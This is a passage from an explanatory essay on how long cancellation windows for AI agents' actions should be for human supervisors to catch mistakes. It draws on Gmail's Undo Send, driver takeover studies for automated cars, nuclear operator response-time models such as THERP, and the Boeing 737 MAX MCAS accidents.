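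She also loses very little by cancelling, because the message comes back as a draft and she can send it again. The Vice writer undoes almost every email at least once. A user could lose as little by cancelling an agent's action if the agent returned the draft and kept the rest of the task intact. If cancelling ends a job that has been running for an hour, people will want to read before they click, so the window has to be longer.

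Undo Send doesn't help with every regretted email. Leggett also mentions messages he regretted only the morning after. The sender of such a message may have known exactly what it said and thought it was a good idea. Neither 30 seconds nor Fujishima's five minutes would be long enough to catch that mistake.

### An agent's outgoing email

When an agent writes the email, the supervisor may know only the instruction she gave. The comparison with Undo Send is strongest if she has read the finished text and told the agent to send it. The countdown then follows her own decision, and 5 to 30 seconds is probably enough to catch a wrong recipient or a missing attachment. The comparison also works fairly well for a very short message, such as a note that she is running ten minutes late, if she is watching. If the agent writes and sends a longer email by itself, a five-second countdown gives her time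 to cancel the email but not to read it first.

Showing less text can help. A line with the recipient and subject takes a few seconds to read and may show that the email is going to the wrong Larry, but not that it offers the wrong discount. To expose a wrong discount, the program could put the manager's original instruction next to the sentence that states the offer. Together they are about 20 words, which take an average reader about five seconds. The program should copy both word for word, since an agent that misread the instruction may also summarise it wrongly.

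Simultaneous emails cause the same problem as simultaneous questions from several coding agents. If the marketing agent announces ten different 120-word emails at once, each with a 30-second window to cancel, an average person has time to read only one before all ten are sent. A person using Gmail normally sends one message at a time and has already spent longer writing it than the window lasts.

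An uncancelled countdown is also weaker evidence of approval for an agent's email than for a Gmail user's. The designer Clayton Miller calls Gmail's technique "delayed passive confirmation", according to O'Reilly's *Temporary Undo*. The sender confirms by doing nothing, but she has already clicked Send. A supervisor who does nothing while an agent's countdown runs may not know that the email exists. Unsung's *An email to the wrong Larry* (2026), a design commentary, praises Gmail for sending the message even if the browser crashes. That is sensible for a message its author wanted to send. If an agent's program followed the same rule and a crash removed the notice from the manager's screen, 2,000 customers could receive an email that no person had read.

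AI Design Patterns suggests countdowns from five seconds to several minutes. Several minutes would give the manager time to read the email and check the discount if she is at her desk, but not if she is at lunch. Undo Send rarely has this problem because its countdown starts when somebody at the screen clicks Send.

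## Drivers taking back control from automated cars

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway until they meet a situation they can't handle, then sound an alarm and hand control back. The driver may be watching a film at that moment, whereas a Gmail user is already looking at the message when the countdown starts. Researchers have timed this handover in thousands of people, many of whom were busy with something else when the alarm sounded.

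SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation. At level 2 the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may do other things but must take over on request.

Suppose a car with level 3 automation is travelling at 100 km/h while its driver reads the news on her phone, and two crashed cars block the lane ahead. The car beeps and shows a message asking her to take over. She has to hear it, put the phone down, look at the road, check her mirrors, choose between braking and changing lanes, and get her hands and feet to the controls. Her *takeover time* runs from the request to her first deliberate action on the controls, which many researchers take as the moment when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car can't continue,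 which here is when it would reach the crashed cars. It corresponds to the length of a cancellation window.

### UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane while the driver does something else. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h.

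When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. According to a summary of the rules on MarkLines, a car-industry information site, the car must at that moment suspend any on-board display the driver is using for something else, such as a film, so that less competes with the request for the driver's attention. An agent's notification cannot suspend the other programs on a manager's screen.

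If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Under the regulation, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this, unless it has a severe fault, when it may start at once. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds.

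A car holding a speed of 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. To leave room for both before a motorway exit, it has to prompt the driver to take over more than half a kilometre ahead.

If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car stops. This is closest to an agent dropping its action when the delay expires. Stopping is safer than driving on into a situation the car can't handle, although a stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard. Stopping can also be harmful in some agent tasks. Dropping an unsent email does little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave neither copy complete.

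### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Nearly all the experiments took place in driving simulators. They yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

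That standard deviation describes how the average times differ between conditions, so a designer can't use it to work out how many individual drivers would miss a deadline. Drivers also differ more from one another in conditions where the average time is longer (the correlation between a condition's mean and its standard deviation was 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to delay the slowest drivers even more.

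To find out what lengthens takeovers, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in the situation | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
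| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each rest on five or fewer experiments. The phone has a large effect partly because drivers have to move their hands back to the controls. In related work that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Age had no clear effect, even though older people react more slowly in laboratory tests.

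Drivers take over faster with practice, and a driver in an experiment may take over nine times in an afternoon. A manager whose agent is nearly always right may be looking for the cancel button for the first time. Because of repeated trials, most published takeover times are shorter than a real first attempt would take.

Drivers also take longer to take back control when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues explain that people may be able to respond quickly but have less reason to when they have time to spare, so they look around and adjust their seat first. In one experiment they include, by Politis and colleagues (2018), drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, 95 percent of those drivers had taken over by about 37 seconds. A review by TRL (2021), a British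 transport research organisation, also found evidence that drivers use all the time they have, sometimes to finish what they were doing.

The formula for the chance of a timely cancellation assumed that the response curve stays the same whatever the length of the window. In driving, the curve shifts with the window. People may not take as long to respond under a ten-second countdown as they do under a one-minute one, so the best test uses the length the designer plans to adopt.

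A longer window still helps, because people use only part of the extra time. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles. On average, drivers had less than a second left after taking over with the shortest budget and almost twelve seconds left with the longest.

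When nothing is urgent, the time drivers take to regain control varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over in ordinary motorway conditions, with no hazard ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were busy with another task were slower and varied more.

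The requests in that experiment came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers had little time to become absorbed in anything else and knew another request was coming. Even so, the slowest response took more than twice the regulation's ten seconds, though that driver would probably have moved faster with a real hazard ahead. Stanton told Traffic Technology Today that designers should accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

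The data on takeover times underrepresent the slowest drivers for two reasons. In an experiment with a collision ahead, recorded takeover times can't be longer than the time to the collision. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the reported averages leave out participants who never reacted. They decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data, because accidents may come from extreme cases that averages don't capture, such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

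### Responding and understanding

A driver can take the wheel before she knows what is happening on the road. TinyFish, a company that publishes on AI agents, describes a simulator study of 79 people in which those who had been reading or watching a video took the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then drifted 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. The takeovers weren't emergencies, and a drift of that size is small in a lane several metres wide. But a test that measured only how quickly drivers took the wheel would have missed the difference between the groups.

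*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* reports that drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds and needed 4.16 seconds to reach a safe position on the road. Drivers who had been watching videos needed 4.74 seconds to reach a safe position, and those who had been reading news needed 4.96. Non-driving activities also delayed the hands, to between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds, so distraction can slow the first response too. In every group, the car took some seconds to reach a safe position after the driver had hold of the wheel. TRL likewise found that drivers may drift across lane boundaries in the first few seconds after taking over.

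In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues give this period its own place in the calculation:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The *takeover buffer* is time that the designer adds beyond the takeover time so that the driver can steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. It also allows for errors in predicting how long a particular driver will take to respond. Earlier researchers measured this interval after the event, as the time left over, but Liang and colleagues argue for setting it in advance.

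They estimated the buffer from ten experiments that had recommended a time budget, subtracting the takeover time from each budget. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. On these figures, a designer who allows only for the takeover time gives the driver less than a third of the recommended time.

The estimate is rough because none of the ten figures is a direct measurement of how long drivers took to recover. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so the average partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to try. One recommendation of 15 seconds also raises the average buffer, which is 5.3 seconds without that experiment.

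An earlier experiment by the same group suggests a similar length. Liang and colleagues (2025) had 57 people each take over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash seven seconds ahead. They varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task the drivers were doing. Nobody crashed. Drivers with five or six seconds left after taking over braked less sharply, felt less at risk and were more satisfied with their performance than drivers with little time left.

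However, every driver had the same seven seconds, so those with five or six seconds left were the ones who had responded within one or two. They may have done better because they had more time, or because they were more alert or faced an easier situation. An experiment that assigned buffers at random could separate these explanations. Most drivers said they wanted more than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to these preferences, which gives about 7.9 seconds for a group whose median takeover time is two seconds, and 10.4 for one whose median is five.

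Too much time may also cause trouble. Liang and colleagues cite tests of two-stage warnings, with one signal to get ready and a second to act. Drivers preferred seven seconds between the signals, and with nine they paid more attention to their other task. Very early requests can also seem like false alarms.

### What a click proves

The same gap exists between clicking a button and knowing what the click allows. TinyFish makes this comparison, calling a click on "approve" a motor response and arguing that most agent systems measure only that. As a commercial publisher in this field, it has an interest in the argument, and it offers no measurements of people supervising agents. The driving evidence supports the distinction but doesn't show how large the gap is for a person at a screen.

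For example, suppose the shop manager approves each of her agent's 120-word emails about three seconds after the notice appears. The log shows that she is present and responds quickly, but also that she can't have read the emails in full, because each takes 30 seconds to read at average speed. Her three-second clicks are evidence about $F(w)$, the chance in the earlier formula that she responds in time, but almost no evidence about $r$, the chance that she recognises a mistake. A company that counts these clicks as reviews is assuming that she would recognise mistakes, which is what it most needs to check.

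Cancelling is different, because if the agent keeps the draft, the manager can cancel first and read it afterwards. She has to understand the draft before approving it, because she can't catch the mistake after that.

Drivers seldom have an easy first response that gives them more time to decide. In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who were short of time or under heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. A programmer can give the manager a "hold" button that stops the countdown without approving or cancelling the agent's action. The delay then only has to be long enough for her to notice the announcement and reach the button, and she can take as long as she needs to read. If she never presses it, the expiry rule still applies.

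### The 2.5 seconds that road engineers allow

Road engineers have allowed for slow responders for much longer. On a bend or over the crest of a hill, a driver must be able to see far enough ahead to stop for an object in the road. The distance has two parts:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ is the time before the driver brakes, and $a$ is the rate of braking. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) sets $t$ at 2.5 seconds and $a$ at 3.4 metres per second squared in *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets*, which guides road design in the United States. At 100 km/h, the car travels 69 metres before the driver brakes and another 113 metres while braking, about 183 metres in all.

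Most drivers brake much sooner. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by de Winter and colleagues (2016) in which people in an automated car braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. Johansson and Rumar (1971), in *Drivers' Brake Reaction Times*, timed 321 drivers on the road who knew that a signal to brake was coming. The median was 0.66 seconds, but one in ten drivers took 1.5 seconds or longer. AASHTO allows roughly another second for events that drivers don't expect, which brings the slowest tenth to about 2.5 seconds or longer.

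The design value of 2.5 seconds is therefore almost four times the median reaction time of the drivers who were expecting a signal. An engineer who used the 0.87-second average instead would provide 45 metres less visible road at 100 km/h, and a driver who needed 2.5 seconds would hit the object.

But 2.5 seconds is meant for drivers who are already watching the road. Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to take over an automated car, or 2.25 seconds in urgent cases. So a delay that is long enough for most people who are paying attention may be long enough for only about half of those who aren't.

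A longer cancellation window delays every action, whereas a longer line of sight adds only a one-time construction cost. The road engineer's method still applies, because it starts from the slow responders and the harm done when they respond too late, but for a minor, reversible action the designer may reasonably accept more late responses.

### How far driving resembles supervising an agent

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in her seat, belted and able to respond, and to ask her to take control if she isn't. Driving experiments therefore cover people who are watching or busy with something else, but not people who are absent. A manager supervising an AI agent may be away from the laptop it is running on.

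The driver's alarm is also hard to mistake because it is loud, comes from her own car, and almost always means that she must act now. An agent's announcement may be one of thirty notifications, most of which require no action. If it appears only as text on a screen, it resembles the visual-only requests that drivers answered 1.41 seconds more slowly, and those drivers had only one screen to watch.

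The driver also knows what to do. She has to steer, brake or do both, and the instructions usually tell her to take over as soon as the request comes. A manager overseeing an AI agent first has to decide whether anything is wrong. A car requests a takeover because it has reached its limits, but an agent that announces a mistaken email gives no warning, because it hasn't detected the mistake. Finding a rare mistake among many correct actions is harder than responding to an alarm, and people get worse at it the longer they watch.

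The manager's job is easier than the driver's in one respect, because she doesn't have to control a moving vehicle after she responds and may need only one click. The takeover buffer of five or six seconds therefore doesn't apply to her, because she may not need any of that time to cancel but may need several times as long to understand an email she hasn't read.

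## Response times assumed for reactor operators and airline pilots

Reactors and airliners mostly run themselves, and their designers have to state in advance how soon the operators or pilots will step in. Nuclear designers generally assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 10, 20 or 30 minutes of an accident. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would counter a runaway stabiliser (a tail surface that keeps moving without their command) almost at once, which is usually taken to mean about four seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other after their crews faced this failure along with several other alerts.

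### Minutes without credit for the operator

When a pipe breaks or a pump fails in a nuclear plant, automatic systems shut down the reactor and start the emergency cooling. Operators in the control room may have to take some of the later steps. To get a licence, the plant's owner must show in a safety analysis that the plant would stay within its design limits in each accident the analysis covers. An operator's action *receives credit* if the analysis counts on it. An earlier edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard on the subject set minimum response times that an action had to meet to receive credit, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards.

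Reactor safety analyses usually assume that operators do nothing for at least the first 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the country and the type of accident. Operators may act sooner, and often do, but the plant has to stay safe if they don't. Designers automate any step that must happen earlier.

These figures are based more on judgement than on measurement. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, a 1984 report by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the reasoning behind a draft US standard, N660. The draft sorted events into classes by how often they happen. The mildest class, which operators expect about once a year, got the shortest time because they know the procedure and feel less stress. The rarest and most severe class got the longest time for the opposite reasons, and the times for the class in between were rough interpolations. According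 to the report, the industry had no comprehensive data on its own operators and relied mainly on expert opinion or on studies of other jobs, such as flying and military work.

The draft divides the operator's response into four phases. The first is shock, when the operator is unable to think and takes no useful action. The second is diagnosis, when the operator reads the instruments, identifies the event and plans a correction. The third is immediate action, and the fourth is further action over a longer period and under less stress. The shop manager's response to her agent's email had similar stages, but the draft also allows time for shock.

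The nuclear practice also requires the plant to reach a safe state without operators if they can't be relied on within the first 20 minutes. By contrast, when a cancellation window proceeds on expiry, the email goes out if the manager does nothing. A designer who followed the nuclear practice would first ask whether the manager can reliably respond within 60 seconds. If she can't, the design shouldn't count on her to cancel the email, and needs an approval gate or an automatic check of the discount.

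### Time available and time required

To decide whether operators can be given a task, nuclear engineers compare the time available with the time required. The time available is the interval between the event and the moment when the plant would exceed a design limit, minus the delay before the first alarm and the time that valves, pumps and water take to have their effect. Under the draft N660 standard, a designer could assign the task to operators only if the time available covered both a minimum wait before anyone acts and the time to carry out the action.

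Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses four quantities for a similar comparison. With them, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = (T_{SW} - T_{delay}) - (T_{1/2} + t_m)$$

Here $T_{SW}$ is the time from the reactor's shutdown until the state the crew must prevent, $T_{delay}$ is the time until the signal that should prompt them, $T_{1/2}$ is their median response time to that signal, and $t_m$ is the time they need to operate the controls. The first bracket is the time available, and the second is the time required.

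Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant will overheat 30 minutes after shutdown and that the alarm sounds after 5 minutes. Crews take a median of 8 minutes to decide what to do and 5 minutes to do it. They have 25 minutes and need 13, so the margin is 12 minutes.

A response time depends on when the clock starts. In 2008 a reviewer of the draft NRC (2008) guidance responded to the phrase "less than 15 minutes" by asking, "Less than 15 minutes from what?" The phrase could have meant 15 minutes from the start of the event or from its detection, which are five minutes apart in the example above. The shop manager's 60-second countdown was ambiguous in the same way, since it had 52 seconds left when the notification reached her.

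Engineers can calculate how long operators have to act from the physics of the plant, but they have to observe people to learn how long they need. For actions that operators take by hand during a fire, draft guidance for the NRC calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the action as far as possible. The current American standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify actions with a time limit and how to calculate, validate, and track that limit.

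Some of the earliest systematic measurements came from the programme that Kozinsky and colleagues were completing. In 1981 and 1982 researchers ran three series of experiments in training simulators, one for boiling-water reactors and two for pressurised-water reactors. Software recorded each control movement, and an observer noted what it couldn't capture. Another group used records of real events at working plants to measure how long operators took to make their first correct manual action.

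The researchers compared the two sets of data and concluded that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for deciding whether to give operators a task. A crew can respond quickly and do the wrong thing. Kozinsky and colleagues objected to the draft N660 standard for the same reason, arguing that "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation." Likewise, a longer cancellation window makes the manager more likely to respond in time but may not help her recognise the mistake.

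They also described a change in procedures that shortened diagnosis. Older procedures required operators to identify the accident and then find the instructions for it. The industry was replacing these with procedures based on symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that operators could act on a confirmed symptom without working out its cause. Putting the manager's instruction next to the agent's offer would shorten her diagnosis in the same way.

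### The lognormal formula

The margin of 12 minutes doesn't say how often a crew would be too late, because half of all crews take longer than the median. To find out, analysts use a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a crew still hasn't responded after a given time. The best-known formula comes from work by the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US power companies, on crews in simulators:

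$$P(\text{no response by } t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t / T_{1/2})}{\sigma}\right)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time the crew has to notice and decide, $T_{1/2}$ is the median response time, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ measures how widely response times spread around the median. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. The formula is the lognormal model of response times from the first section, and $1 - P$ is the response curve.

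In the example, the crew has 25 minutes after the alarm and needs 5 of them to operate the controls, so $t$ is 20 minutes. The median is 8 minutes. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5.

1. The ratio of $t$ to the median is 20 / 8 = 2.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.916.
2. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.83.
3. $\Phi(1.83)$ is 0.966, so the chance that the crew hasn't responded in time is 0.034, or about 1 in 30.

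If crews varied more, with $\sigma$ at 0.8, the same median and margin would give a failure chance of about 13 percent. For a failure chance of 1 in 100, the first crew would need 26 minutes to decide, and the second, with $\sigma$ at 0.8, would need 51. The spread matters as much as the median, and a designer who has timed only a few people will have a poor estimate of the spread.

When the NRC proposed guidance on crediting manual actions in 2009, some comments asked for more help with uncertainty in both the time available and the time required, according to an NRC notice. The NRC later paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways of estimating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. A separate NRC data report says the agency had begun to analyse a much larger body of research on how task times vary.

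The formula also assumes that every crew responds eventually, because $P$ falls towards zero as $t$ grows. It leaves out the crew that misreads an instrument and settles on the wrong explanation, and the manager who never sees the notification. Nuclear analysts estimate the probabilities of such errors separately and add them to $P$.

### THERP's diagnosis curve

The most widely known time-reliability curve comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each and combines them. The final version appeared in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The handbook's time-reliability curve gives the probability that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an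 abnormal event within a given time.

| Minutes after the first clear signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 |

These are THERP's nominal values for a single event. Between 10 and 30 minutes, the chance of failure falls by a factor of ten every ten minutes, which makes a limit of 20 or 30 minutes look safe. A lognormal curve with a median of 4.3 minutes and a $\sigma$ of 0.66 matches the values at 10 and 20 minutes and gives just under 0.002 at 30, so the two models roughly agree over the range that matters most for design.

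The agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the values in THERP's curve are largely the judgement of specialists rather than the result of timing thousands of crews. THERP's other error probabilities rest on judgement and sparse data, much of it from the 1960s and from outside the nuclear industry. The lower end of the curve would also be hard to confirm in a simulator, because researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate at 30 minutes was below 1 in 1,000.

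Kozinsky and colleagues found THERP of limited use for their purpose because it concentrated on visible actions, such as turning a switch, and offered no way to estimate how long a task would take. Julius (2022), in *Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, reports that critics still say the method is outdated, lacks a model of thinking, and accounts for only one influence on performance, stress. The NRC has published the conclusions of an international study that tested the predictions of several methods like THERP against evidence from real performance. Researchers still time crews, as Jung (2024) did with simulator data from South Korea in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*.

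If a second abnormal event occurs while the crew is still working on the first, the handbook starts the curve for the second event about ten minutes later. A crew with 20 minutes then has a 10 percent chance of failing to diagnose the second event, compared with 1 percent for a single event. The size of the delay is again a judgement, but the handbook does allow for an alarm taking longer to understand when there are others, which Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX left out.

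### Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

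*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. In the runaway stabiliser procedure, pilots disconnect the electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

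The NTSB's report describes the expected response as "immediate" and gives no number of seconds. The four-second figure became public through other investigations. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing's testing had found a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and that a reaction slower than ten seconds made the failure catastrophic.

Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The "major" category covers failures that might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The classification determined how much protection the design needed, so an error in the assumed response time could weaken the safeguards against the failure.

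Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots felt heavier forces on the control column and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn as the stabiliser moved. But Boeing didn't simulate a cause, so the pilots received none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor would have set off.

### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker activated, vibrating the control column to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for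 ten seconds. The crew corrected the movement, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but the last few corrections weren't enough, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

A test that measured only whether the pilots countered the movement would have recorded more than 20 responses. The crew was alert and active throughout but didn't disconnect the motor, which would have ended the problem. Their responses, like a manager's click on "approve" three seconds after a notification appears, showed that they had reacted but gave little evidence that they understood what was happening.

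On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They too countered several movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on to check, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, only one of which was for a runaway stabiliser.

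Soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew had a stick shaker warning, conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and a general caution alert. MCAS then moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected the movement with his trim switches about three seconds after it stopped, or roughly twelve seconds after it began. He may already have been pulling back on the column, but the switch correction took about three times the assumed four seconds.

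The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to do this and to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. But the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric corrections, which suggests that they had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

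The Ethiopian crew found the right switch, but that wasn't enough because the earlier movements had left the aircraft hard to recover. Liang and colleagues' takeover buffer in driving is meant to leave a person time to put things right after the first response. Likewise, an agent may have already sent 600 of 2,000 emails when a person cancels it.

The aircraft also shows the danger of an action that resumes after a person cancels it. On these flights, each correction gave the crew about five seconds before the action resumed. Similarly, if a marketing agent announces the same wrong email again every time the manager cancels it, she has to catch it every time. A cancellation should hold until she lifts it. The relevant response time is how long a person takes to reach the action that ends the problem.

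### The NTSB's conclusions on simultaneous alerts

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for the impact" of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. On the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, the crews' responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "were faced with multiple alarms and alerts at the same time," according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

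Pilots respond more slowly to simultaneous alerts because they have to work out which alert is the cause and which are consequences, and each may point to a different checklist. The research the NTSB cites also suggests that competing alerts can take up and narrow a person's attention, so that the response comes late or addresses the wrong problem. The board saw a parallel in Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages that didn't help the crew recognize that ice had blocked the airspeed probes.

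Modern aircraft systems share information, so when one sensor fails, every system that depends on it may report a problem. Adding alerts can therefore make the original fault harder to find, even if each alert is accurate.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing, and then the makers of all other US-certified transport aircraft, reassess any case in which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and appropriately to a failure. The reassessment was to take into account every alert that might accompany the failure. The NTSB also asked for validated methods for testing such assumptions, and for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots the most urgent action first.

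The board worked from the preliminary accident reports and didn't test how long other crews would take with all the alerts sounding. It acknowledged that training, operations and the pilots' previous experience also affect how people respond. Someone defending Boeing's assumption could cite the previous Lion Air crew, who eventually found the procedure, but no designer would accept only one crew in three landing safely. The board's argument also doesn't depend on how good the pilots were, because the real failure came with several more cues than the few clear ones in Boeing's test.

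US regulations already required alerts that crews could easily understand in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided." A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had also warned that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design, but neither the rule nor the warning led to a realistic test.

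### Measuring a response time for an agent's user

Reactor operators usually have minutes to respond and pilots may have seconds, so neither figure applies to a person supervising an agent, though the procedure for arriving at a figure does.

A designer has to start by defining the task, because timing the easiest version of it gives the wrong answer. The manager has to notice the wrong discount and then stop the email. Timing her on "press cancel when the notice appears" would repeat the flaw in Boeing's test, in which the pilots experienced the movement without the confusion that would come with it.

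The test should then take place in the conditions the user will meet. The manager would use her own phone and computer on an ordinary working day, with her other notifications on and no warning of the test. The company can use a test version of the agent that announces a mistaken email but sends nothing, and record whether she responds, when she stops the email, and whether she stops it for the right reason. If the agent usually announces several actions together, the test should too.

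The designer should start from a high percentile of the timed responses and add a margin for conditions that the test couldn't reproduce. Starting from the median can leave a large chance that the person responds too late, even with a margin added. The margin should be larger if the test timed only twenty or thirty responses, because the estimate of the 95th percentile then depends on the one or two slowest.

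A response time measured in a test is valid only while the conditions of the test still apply. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan its staff use to review nuclear plants, calls for a new review when a potentially significant modification affects the role of the staff, their tasks, or the sequence, timing or workload of their actions. Its example is a plant that replaces an automatic action with a manual one. Higgins and O'Hara (2000), in *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions*, had proposed criteria for reviewing such changes. By the NRC standard, Anthropic's 60-second limit on questions in Claude Code would have needed a review wherever users relied on the questions for safety, because it changed both the timing of a human action and the result of missing it. Even a new source of notifications can make an old measurement useless,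 because the person has more to sort through before reaching the one that matters.

Reactor operators and pilots also work under unusually favourable conditions. They train for emergencies in simulators and follow written procedures. The rules keep them at the controls while the machine is running, so the share of time they spend away, in the formula for cancelling a mistake, is close to zero. An agent's user may never have practised cancelling anything, may not know that a window is open, and may be asleep when it closes. A response time measured on trained crews is therefore optimistic for her, even when her task is simpler. Timing her only while she is at her desk leaves out the occasions when a window is most likely to fail.

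## Experiments on people watching for rare mistakes

A person supervising an AI agent has to find its mistakes without the alarms that drivers, reactor operators and pilots had, and weeks may pass between mistakes. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, and several groups have recently tested people who supervise AI agents.

### Mackworth's clock

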